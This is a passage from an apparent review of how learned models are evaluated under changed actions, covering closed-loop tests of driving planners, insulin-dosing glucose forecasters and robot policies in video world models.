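Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the safe gap. The car speeds up until it approaches its target speed or the gap becomes too small. Given a route, the rule can also serve as a planner.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
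| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (IDM variants and simulation) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed and a learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, a small network that Dauner and colleagues built themselves, forecasts best in the comparison but is among the worst at driving. It receives the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, but no information about other vehicles. A rule more than twenty years old drives better than every learned planner in the comparison.

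Two mechanisms explain the gap. First, an open-loop test penalises harmless differences. In one scenario, IDM picks a different lane from the human and stays safely on the road, so its forecast scores badly even though its driving scores well. Second, an open-loop test hides errors that accumulate, because it puts the car back on the human's path before every forecast. If uncorrected, a heading error of one degree at 15 metres per second moves the car about 26 centimetres sideways each second, or almost four metres over a 15-second drive, which is more than the width of a typical lane. PDM-Open failed in this way in the same scenario, extrapolating its own small errors until the car left the road.

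PDM-Open also has the copycat problem. With only the car's current motion as input, it scored 69 in the open-loop test and 51 in IDM traffic. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered the IDM traffic score to 38.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that open-loop and closed-loop scores measure different things. It takes PDM-Closed's planned path and uses a network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. The open-loop score rises from 42 to 84, while the car drives exactly as before. When the network adjusts the whole path, the open-loop score rises to 87, but the closed-loop score falls from 92 to 58.

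Open-loop results aren't always so misleading. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic scenes in a simulator, includes AD-MLP among its five baselines. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst, completing 1% of its scenarios. *DriveE2E* attributes this agreement to a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes offers, and argues that open-loop tests keep some value when the scenarios are hard enough. That is plausible, since a model can no longer score well by going straight, but agreement about the worst model is weak evidence that open-loop tests can rank the good ones.

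### When a traffic model loses control of one car

nuPlan's traffic either replays a recording or follows a simple rule. Developers would like something more realistic, so they train world models of traffic and then train driving policies inside them. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, asked whether the usual ranking of traffic models identifies those that suit this purpose.

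The ranking comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition based on the robotaxi company's recordings. A model receives the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 continuations of it. The challenge compares these with what really happened on nine measures:

- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration;
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision and collisions;
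- distance to the road edge and departures from the road.

The more probable the real values are under the model's continuations, the higher its realism score.

During the competition, the model moves every road user, including the car that made the recording. Its prediction is a product of two factors:

P(scene | history) = P(controlled car's action | history) × P(other road users' movements | history).

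When a developer trains a policy inside the model, the policy replaces the first factor, and the model has to predict traffic around a car it no longer controls. To imitate this, Schofield and colleagues ran each scenario twice, first with the model moving everything, then with the controlled car replaying its original path while the model moved the rest. The original path is a good choice because the recording contains the other road users' real responses only to that path.

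In one recorded scenario, the driver stopped at a junction as the light turned yellow. When the model TrafficBots V1.5 moved every vehicle, the controlled car went straight through instead. When the controlled car replayed the recorded stop, the simulated car behind it did not react and ran into it. A policy that trains in this traffic and is penalized for collisions will learn not to stop at yellow lights.

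For each scenario, the researchers computed

Δ = realism when the model moves every vehicle − realism when the controlled car replays its path.

A large positive Δ means losing control of one car made the simulation worse. But replay also improves the score, because the controlled car's movements then match reality exactly. The researchers therefore computed a second Δ that leaves that car out. That version misses collisions with the controlled car, so they counted the traffic model as confused if either Δ exceeded 0.05. They used 4,393 scenarios and trained all three models on the same data.

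| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenarios with confused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but fails twice as often when the controlled car replays its path. According to the paper's abstract, top-ranking models fail in this test, yet SMART has the best realism score of the three and rarely fails. The realism score is therefore a poor guide to how often these models fail, and a high score doesn't imply frequent failure.

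Schofield and colleagues trace the difference to training. GUMP and TrafficBots trained on their own rollouts, in which they controlled every vehicle, so they could learn to produce futures that work only if all the vehicles coordinate. SMART learned to predict the next step from recorded states, in which it controlled no vehicles. In this case, open-loop training produced the more robust simulator. Control dropout gives the other models some experience of vehicles they don't control, by making a random tenth of the vehicles follow their recorded paths during training.

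The competition also misses some errors because it scores only some road users. It may leave out those that affect the controlled car's behaviour, such as a vehicle the car has to brake for. The researchers used an existing set of labels for these "causal agents" and found that replay changed TrafficBots' realism by an average of 0.042 for causal agents, compared with 0.025 for the standard selection. When they scored both groups together, the share of confused scenarios rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

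SMART's near-zero result does not establish that its simulated traffic responds correctly to the controlled car. The second Δ would also be close to zero if a model moved the other vehicles with no regard to that car, because replaying the car's path would leave them unchanged. SMART's high realism makes it unlikely that the car has no effect at all on its simulated traffic. The replayed path is also one that a human chose, so the test does not show how the traffic would respond to a sudden swerve that nobody made, and there is no recording of such a swerve to compare with.

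### Staged collisions

Ordinary recordings contain almost no crashes, so Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, simulated some. They took their scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They trained a neural renderer on each of 14 nuScenes sequences. This network learns a scene from its camera images and can then draw it from new viewpoints or with a recorded vehicle moved to a new place.

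The test runs as a loop. The renderer draws the camera images, the planner chooses a path, a controller turns it into steering and acceleration, and a model of the car computes the next position. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it will crash after about four seconds. In the "stationary" scenarios, a vehicle stands in its lane. In the "frontal" ones, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, so braking only softens the impact and the car has to swerve. In the "side" ones, a vehicle crosses from a side road. Each scenario runs 100 times with small variations, and the score for a run is

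5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction).

A planner that always halves the impact speed but never avoids the crash therefore scores 2.

UniAD and VAD, the camera systems that did well on nuScenes, failed severely, even though their perception modules located the other vehicle accurately. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the rendered images were too poor for the systems to see anything. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a frontal score of 2.38 for its own driving model and calls it the state of the art. A planner could get that score by avoiding just under half of the crashes and hitting the other vehicle at full speed in the rest.

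### Driving policies in late 2026

More recent policies do better, but their developers still have to counter the same shortcuts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes an open driving policy that uses a front camera and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public data. The paper identifies two inputs as likely shortcuts. One is the car's own speed, which leads a policy to keep going and brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The other is the target points that mark the route, because a policy may steer towards a point even when it lies off the road.

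KE:SAI addresses this by withholding the speed reading and target points at first. The network learns to recognise the scene from images, then learns to drive with the speed reading, and receives target points only in the last stage. Even then, training drops each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). If some drivers go left at a fork and others go right, a network that minimises its average error predicts a path between the two. KE:SAI's new policy instead learns the separate options and picks one.

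According to KE:SAI, its policy outperforms NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of data. With the same weights, KE:SAI's policy also performs about as well on six benchmarks as the best published policies that learn only by imitation. This is good evidence that the shortcuts are treatable and that the result doesn't depend on tuning for one test. But these are the developer's own comparisons, they leave out policies refined by closed-loop training, and a policy can outperform another and still crash often. About seven hours of the KE:SAI policy's training data came from AlpaSim's own scenes, which may have slightly improved its results there.

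### The models inside a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test lets the planner's mistakes accumulate, but the simulated world is itself a set of models, most obviously of traffic. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that both of nuPlan's versions of traffic are wrong. Replayed vehicles ignore the controlled car and so behave too aggressively, while vehicles that follow IDM are too passive. Objects can also appear suddenly when a planner drives faster than the human did. The human's recorded path, which caused no crash in reality, scores 94 in replayed traffic and only 80 in IDM traffic, although some of the points are lost because nuPlan's controller drifts off the path.

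Doing well in both versions is stronger evidence for a planner than doing well in only one. PDM-Closed scores 93 and 92, but it has an advantage it would not have on a real road. It chooses between candidate paths by simulating them with the same model of the car that nuPlan uses, and it scores them by criteria that closely resemble nuPlan's own. Part of its result therefore comes from how well the planner matches the test.

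The rendered images also come from a learned model. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked that UniAD and VAD perceived rendered scenes well, and that their open-loop results did not suffer when rendered images replaced real ones. This is reassuring for views close to the recorded path, where the renderer had many photographs to learn from, but a hard swerve takes the car to viewpoints the original cameras never had. Li and colleagues cited such gaps between simulation and reality as one reason researchers had kept to open-loop tests.

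NeuroNCAP also simplifies the car, describing it by its position, heading and speed and limiting its steering and acceleration to plausible values. This description leaves out loss of tyre grip, which could decide whether a real emergency swerve succeeds. The renderer handles only rigid objects, so the staged collisions include no pedestrians, and the researchers removed all other moving traffic. They describe passing their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Calling it necessary assumes that any failure is the planner's fault, but in Schofield and colleagues' yellow-light example the fault lay with the simulated car behind.

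## Blood glucose models and automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Many wear a pump that delivers a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly at meals. A continuous glucose monitor, which has a sensor under the skin, measures glucose about every five minutes. In automated insulin delivery, software uses these readings to predict future glucose levels and adjust the pump. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Lower levels can cause confusion, seizures, coma or death, and long periods at higher levels damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

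The controller needs to predict glucose given the patient's history and the dose it chooses to give, written P(glucose | history, do(dose)). A dose based on a wrong forecast is hard to correct because insulin acts for hours and cannot be removed from the body. A pump that has given too much can only stop giving more, whereas a car can often replan moments after a bad decision.

### Why insulin can appear to raise glucose

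Pump users usually calculate a meal bolus from the amount of carbohydrate they are about to eat, so food and insulin appear in the recordings together and in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The patient takes one unit for every 12 grams, which is slightly too little. After a meal with I units of insulin, glucose changes by

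4 × 12I − 40I = +8I.

In the recordings, then, glucose rises by 8 mg/dL for each unit of insulin given. A model that predicts this change as a × carbohydrate + b × insulin fits the recordings perfectly whenever 12a + b = 8. The true values, a = 4 and b = −40, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0 and b = 8, which would mean that food has no effect and insulin raises glucose. Giving one unit of insulin without a meal would distinguish the two models, since the first predicts a fall of 40 mg/dL and the second predicts a rise of 8 mg/dL.

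This is a problem of coverage if the patient logs every meal. Unlogged meals turn it into hidden confounding, because the patient knew about food that is missing from the model's data. In OhioT1DM, a widely used data set of 12 people, one participant logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. Automated pumps add another misleading correlation because they give more insulin when glucose is already rising.

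### Two networks with the same accuracy

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) compared two neural networks trained on six weeks of data from one OhioT1DM participant. Both used her glucose sensor readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. One network received the doses and carbohydrate as raw numbers. In the other, fixed filters first converted each dose and meal into an estimate of how much was still active in the body. Insulin and food have different time courses, so the filters helped to separate their effects.

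To see what the networks had learned, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Start with the network's average prediction and reveal the actual inputs one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders, of which there are six for three inputs:

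contribution of insulin = average of (prediction once insulin is revealed − prediction just before).

For a simple linear model, this equals b × (dose − average dose). In the invented example, a dose two units above average contributes −80 mg/dL in the correct model and +16 mg/dL in the wrong one.

The researchers then let each network suggest corrective doses. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dL, a program tried a range of doses in the network and chose the one with the lowest value of

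(predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose².

| | Raw inputs | Filtered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square), 30 minutes ahead | 21.43 mg/dL | 21.67 mg/dL |
| Typical error, 60 minutes ahead | 33.16 mg/dL | 33.45 mg/dL |
| Effect of insulin on the forecast, according to SHAP | Mostly raises it | Mostly lowers it |
| Median corrective insulin, using the 30-minute forecast | 0 units | 4.3 units |
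| Median time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, using the 30-minute forecast | 60.9% | 80.7% |

The network with raw inputs was slightly more accurate, but it had learned that insulin raises glucose. It never led to a corrective dose, so the patient's time in range was the same as without advice. When the forecast is above 120 and rises with insulin, each extra unit increases both terms of the formula, so the best dose is zero. The mistake was fairly harmless here because the program acted only when glucose was high. A similar program that used the same network and also acted on forecasts below 120 could recommend insulin to raise glucose.

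The improvement to 80.7% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from five post-meal periods of one patient, chosen for her careful records. ReplayBG, a program from the same research group, fitted physiological equations to each period and calculated what her glucose would have been with the suggested doses, which she never received. Insulin lowers glucose in those equations, so a network with the wrong sign for insulin's effect was bound to do badly. The comparison shows how much harm that error can do, but it cannot confirm that the other network had the size of the effect right.

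SHAP cannot confirm it either, because SHAP describes the network, not the patient. Prendin and colleagues give the example of exercise, which lowers glucose. If a model learns the wrong effect of food because of exercise, SHAP will correctly show that carbohydrate adds little to the model's forecast or even lowers it. Someone who knows physiology has to notice that the model is wrong. They can easily check the direction of insulin's effect, but they can't look up how much two units will lower a particular person's glucose on a particular evening.

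### The UVA/Padova simulator

Testing unusual insulin doses on people is dangerous, so researchers mostly use virtual patients. The best-known ones come from a simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. One set of equations tracks glucose from the stomach through the gut and into the blood, and a linked set describes insulin. Other models add sensor and pump errors. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the glucose model was based on data from 204 healthy people, including measurements of glucose and insulin in their blood plasma and estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood. The developers then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes.

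A virtual patient is a set of parameter values for these equations. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the developers drew the values from a joint distribution, which preserves how the parameters vary together. They first made 100 virtual adults, then 100 children with higher insulin sensitivity and 100 adolescents with lower sensitivity.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop control. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) shows that simulated trials replaced the animal stage of development and that clinical trials still followed. The agency did not accept the simulator as proof that a controller works in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a review that describes the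 simulator, warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. It recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs, which is fast because a day of closed-loop control takes less than two seconds to simulate.

The warning proved necessary in closed-loop clinical trials, where patients had hypoglycaemia (low glucose) much more often than the virtual patients in the 2008 simulator, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. Underestimating hypoglycaemia is a particularly serious error in a simulator for insulin controllers because it makes an aggressive controller look safe.

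The developers responded in 2013 by changing how insulin acts at low glucose and adding glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far. The 2014 paper found that the revised simulator matched the glucose traces of a clinical trial, but a match with one trial is limited evidence about other doses and conditions. In the revised version, a virtual patient still responded identically to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, a basic fault described in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. A 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day.

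### Blood samples and sensor readings

A closed-loop trial needs a record of what happened to the patient's glucose, and the sensor that guides the pump provides one for free. Unfortunately, the controller hides that sensor's errors. Write the reading as

reading = blood glucose + sensor error.

If the controller holds the sensor reading at a target, the patient's blood glucose equals the target minus the sensor error, and the log doesn't show the error. For example, if the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high all night and the controller brings the reading down to a target of 110, the patient's blood glucose is 60, which is dangerously low, but the log shows it on target. A laboratory measurement of a blood sample would show the 60, because it doesn't rely on the sensor or the controller.

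The sensor also measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) call this a "noisy proxy" for blood glucose in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*. A second sensor that doesn't guide the pump would remove the feedback problem, but it would still measure glucose in that fluid.

The same weakness affects forecasting scores. A model that predicts a reading of 110 on the night in the example gets a perfect score, although it has missed the danger. Learned models depend on sensor data because there is so much of it. A recent data set, AZT1D, contains 26,707 hours of records from 25 people, and drawing blood every five minutes for that long would not be feasible. A shorter study with blood samples can check whether the sensor readings are reliable in the situations that matter, especially at low glucose and after large doses.

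### Forecasts under changed doses

Lee and colleagues tested a planner that was free to choose insulin doses for ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. The training data were recorded while these adults took insulin by the standard meal formula. After each meal, the planner sampled 50 possible boluses, predicted four hours of glucose for each and picked the one with the lowest predicted risk. The predictions came from either a neural network trained on the recordings or the rules in Loop, an open-source insulin delivery system, which models food and insulin separately.

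| | Neural network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error on standard dosing, 30 minutes ahead | 11.6 mg/dL | 18.5 mg/dL |
| Error on familiar pairs of meal and dose, 4 hours ahead | 22.7 mg/dL | 48.7 mg/dL |
| Error on unfamiliar pairs, 4 hours ahead | 62.8 mg/dL | 50.4 mg/dL |
| Median time in range when choosing doses | 77.1% | 86.2% |

The network predicts far better than Loop on familiar pairs, but its error nearly triples on unfamiliar ones, while Loop's hardly changes. A planner that considers doses at random will keep producing unfamiliar pairs, so the network's advantage on recordings is of little use there. The test may have favored Loop somewhat, since the simulator, like Loop, treats food and insulin as separate processes. Lee and colleagues expect learned forecasters to do better than rules once they correctly predict the separate effects of food and insulin.

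Newer forecasters have had similar results in this kind of test. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, trained seven forecasters on virtual patients under a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller. They then reran episodes with the same patient, history and future meals but a different insulin plan. When they changed the basal rate, six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction of the effect in more than 90% of cases. The seventh forecaster's design prevented it from responding to insulin at all.

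The training data explain this failure. The forecasters received the future insulin plan as an input, but in the training episodes that plan was a log of how Control-IQ had reacted as glucose rose and fell. High basal insulin later in the episode therefore indicated that glucose was about to be high, much as the brake light in the driving example indicated that the driver was braking. Each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with a 65.5 mg/dL rise in glucose in the recorded episodes, but with an 11.5 mg/dL fall when the researchers changed the plan themselves.

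Most of the forecasters did better with boluses. The best one predicted the right direction in 86% of cases, but it picked the best bolus in only 6% of episodes. For basal insulin, the highest success rate was 11%, the rate expected from random choice among the nine options. These success rates need some caution because the researchers defined the "best" dose by glucose over four hours. Insulin still active after that can cause a later low, so the definition may favour large doses. However, the forecasters still chose poorly when the researchers excluded the largest doses.

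Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, ran the test on real pump records from the AZT1D dataset. They took moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added an insulin bolus of up to two units to the input, and checked whether the glucose forecast fell or stayed the same. With two units added, the forecast fell or stayed the same in 1% of cases for an LSTM network, 11% for a GRU network and 41% for a transformer. The GRU responded correctly this rarely although it had the lowest 30-minute error of all the models on the data with complete basal records.

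Their own model reached 85%. It combines a network with a short physiological equation,

rate of change of glucose = −k × (glucose − resting level) − s × active insulin + c × active carbohydrate,

in which s and c cannot be negative. Training penalises the network both for missing the sensor reading and for disagreeing with the equation. The equation alone gets the direction right every time, by construction, but its forecasts are less accurate.

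A model used for dosing must predict the size of insulin's effect as well as its direction. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a two-unit bolus lowered the median forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL after an hour. At that rate, a planner trying to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL within the hour would order about 30 units. If insulin is stronger than the model predicts, the result is an overdose. By contrast, the network in Prendin and colleagues' study that had the wrong sign for insulin's effect recommended no dose. Zhang and colleagues propose their model for early warnings, where this error matters less. They had no measured outcome for the added insulin because the patients never took it.

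Other developers also build in the direction of insulin's effect. *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) penalises a forecaster during training if insulin raises its glucose predictions or if the effect is implausibly large, and tests the result in the UVA/Padova simulator. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also uses clinical data, but its test on those data is only open-loop, comparing its doses with those that clinicians had recommended.

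Evidence from people remains scarce. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Cappon and Facchinetti of eight "digital twins", models fitted to individual patients. The reviewers named the lack of real-world validation as one of the two main barriers to using the twins. Both had worked on the SHAP study, and ReplayBG was one of the eight twins they reviewed.

Randomising between two boluses that a doctor considers equally acceptable would be safer than testing unusual doses. Suppose the boluses differ by half a unit, which changes glucose by 20 mg/dL, and that glucose after meals otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL. About 100 meals with each dose would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. One patient would eat those 200 meals in a little over two months. The trial would measure the effect of small changes near the usual dose,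 but not of the large departures that an optimiser might find.

### Lows, illness, exercise and blocked infusion sets

Namazi and Shakeri also tested hypoglycaemia warnings on data from patients in four clinical trials, with alarm thresholds set to allow about two false alarms per patient per day. The forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' notice of 68% of the lows that did not closely follow an insulin bolus, but only 50% of those that began within half an hour after one.

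Illness is harder to study because it is rare in the data and changes how the body responds to insulin. If each of the 25 people in AZT1D were ill for one week a year, eight weeks of recording would contain about 27 days of illness in total. Zhang and colleagues tested on the final fifth of the data, which would include only about five of those days, too few to affect the average error much.

Exercise is more common, but the standard simulator, UVA/Padova, still did not model it in 2022, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* pointed out. The paper instead used a virtual population with an exercise model. The population's developers built it from the data of 20 patients and validated it by making virtual twins of the same 20. This tests how well the model fits those patients, but not how well it predicts anyone else's response.

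An infusion set is the thin tube and needle that carry insulin from the pump into the body. If it becomes blocked, the pump may log a dose that the patient never receives. The model then receives the wrong action as input, so it overestimates the active insulin and may attribute the rise in glucose to an unlogged meal. Simulation is well suited to testing rare faults like this. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, mentions simulated tests with sensor dropouts, communication failures and unannounced meals. To simulate a blockage, a tester would cut the delivered insulin to zero and leave the log unchanged. Namazi and Shakeri's test includes a basal rate of zero, but the forecaster receives that rate as an input.

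## Robot policies tested in a generated video world and on real robots

A robot arm can usually repeat a tabletop task many times without harming anyone, whereas trying an unusual insulin dose on a patient is dangerous. Researchers can therefore run the same robot policies in a world model and on real robots and compare the success rates. If the rates agree, the model could replace many of the real trials, which are slow, and simulate some that are too dangerous to run.

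### The Veo simulator

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) compares robot policies in generated video and on real robots. The researchers turned the text-to-video model Veo 2 into a simulator of ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, by training it further on robot recordings. Given the current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses, the model generates the images that would follow. It generates the views from the robot's four cameras (one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist) together, as tiles of a single picture.

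The researchers tested eight versions ("checkpoints") of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It outputs one second of movement at a time, as 50 commands. In the simulator, the policy outputs its first movements from a real photograph, Veo generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to output its next movements. This closed loop repeats until the episode ends at eight seconds.

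The five tasks had instructions such as "put the brown bar into the lunch bag's top pocket". The researchers varied the object positions, table clutter, background and wording, including spelling mistakes and instructions in Spanish. They tried the resulting 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the simulator and on the robot. Human evaluators marked each generated video as a success or a failure. If eight policies each made one real attempt at each combination, that would account for 640 of the study's more than 1,600 real trials.

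The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were lower than they should have been. Poor simulation of contact is a likely reason. Choromanski and colleagues name contact, particularly with small objects, as a weakness of the model, and show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

### Changed scenes and unsafe behaviour

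The researchers also tested five of the policies in scenes unlike those in the training data. An image editor altered the overhead photograph, and another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth behind the objects;
- a small soft toy, about 8 to 10 centimetres long, as a distraction;
- a large soft toy, about 25 to 30 centimetres long;
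- an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, such as a toy jeep or a teacup.

They then rebuilt these scenes on real tables. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most, and the real trials showed the same order. The videos also suggested a reason for the failures with unfamiliar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which had been in its training data.

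When the researchers compared policies with one another, the simulator's predictions followed the real results well for the cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

Finally, the researchers used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept those where working out what was safe required both the picture and the request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand beside the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

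This is a good use of a simulator, because the real trial can confirm a predicted hazard at little risk. But finding the hazards that the simulator missed would require real trials of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

### Measuring agreement

Studies like this one usually report two statistics. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when real success rates are plotted against predicted ones. If xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ the predicted one, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

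r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect rising line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. Whenever the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the real difference between their success rates. The MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages over the n policies:

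MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ [ |xᵢ − xⱼ| if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0 ].

Suppose three policies succeed on real robots 50%, 52% and 80% of the time. A simulator that swaps the ranking of the first two has an MMRV of (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.3 percentage points, usually written 0.013. Swapping the second and third instead raises it to (0 + 28 + 28)/3, or about 18.7 percentage points (0.187).

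Neither statistic requires the predicted rates to be correct, as three invented simulators show.

| | Real robot | Halves every success rate | Halves every failure rate | Right order, wrong spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Policy B | 40% | 20% | 70% | 2% |
| Policy C | 60% | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| Policy D | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
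| MMRV | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, in percentage points | | −25 | +25 | −33 |

The simulator that halves every success rate and the one that halves every failure rate both have a perfect correlation and a perfect ranking, although the second makes a robot that drops one object in five appear to drop one in ten. The average error shows that these two simulators are inaccurate. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in a video model, reports it as the "mean bias error". The last column shows why *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reports MMRV alongside the correlation, since a simulator can rank policies perfectly even when its success rates are not linearly related to the real ones.

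A video model's predictions can also correlate highly with true success rates yet misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two video models on eight policies, using a conventional physics simulator as the reference. One model had a correlation of 0.91, but for the three strongest policies, with true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, it predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, ranking the best of the three last. The other model, PrimeSim's own, ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

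A constant bias is fairly easy to correct if some real trials are available. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40% of 1,000 simulated trials, and in 60 scenes tried both ways, the real robot succeeds 18 percentage points more often than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 58%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this idea to construct confidence intervals for real performance. In its robot experiments, 100 additional simulations were enough to make the interval narrower than the standard one. Further simulation helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the measured difference between real and simulated success rates.

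### Imagined successes

Veo predicted too few successes. Many other robot world models predict too many, probably because most of their training videos show successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026) altered prompts so that the task should fail, and human annotators checked whether the generated robot succeeded anyway. The robot succeeded in 60% of clips from DreamDojo-2B, 38% from Happy Horse and none from Wan2.1-14B. With about 30 clips per model, the difference between 60% and 38% could be due to chance, but both models' differences from Wan2.1-14B are too large for that. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same fault in its comparison models, which showed tasks being completed after failed grasps.

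The obvious remedy is to train on failures as well. *ProWorld* (2026) did this and compared its predictions with real outcomes for 12 policy-task pairs. According to its fitted lines, if a policy really succeeds 10% of the time, a model trained without the failure data would predict 26% and one trained with it would predict 19%. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it barely reflects this improvement.

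In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model, HF-WM, about failure without videos of failures. HF-WM first learned from recordings of robots and of human hands. The researchers then altered the actions in successful robot recordings, for example by opening the gripper after a grasp or shifting the arm to one side. No robot carried out the altered actions, so HF-WM had no real video of their results to learn from. Instead, it generated four videos for each altered action, and training favoured the ones that scored best with two automatic judges. One judge checked whether the robot moved as commanded. The other, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), answered eight yes-or-no questions about the physics, such as whether objects floated without support.

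Both judges were necessary. When only the physics judge scored the videos, HF-WM tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible movements that contradicted the command. With both judges, a cup fell after the gripper opened instead of hanging in mid-air as it had before.

To measure how well the generated robot followed its commands, Tu and colleagues used another network to infer the actions from each video. On 100 real executions that had failed, the error was 0.374 when this stage of training used only unaltered actions and 0.336 when it also used altered ones. On successful executions, it was 0.328 in both cases. The altered actions therefore seem to have helped on failed executions, as intended, though this measure covers the robot's movements and not what happened to the objects.

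### Six policies and 540 replays

Tu and colleagues then used HF-WM to evaluate six policies from RoboArena, a public comparison on real robots, with the same 90 sessions for each policy. HF-WM generated the rest of each video from the first image and the actions, and GPT-5 classified the task as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

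The predicted ranking was almost perfect. The MMRV of 0.002 comes from two policies that tied in the predictions but differed by one success on real robots, which gives (1/90)/6 ≈ 0.002. A difference of one success in 90 is far too small to establish which of the two is better.

But the HF-WM test was not closed-loop, because the model replayed actions that each policy had chosen in response to the real scene. Those actions may reveal the outcome, because a robot that misses an object may go back for it, while one that has picked it up moves on to the box. In the Veo study, the policy had to react to generated images, so an early mistake in the video could change everything the robot did afterwards.

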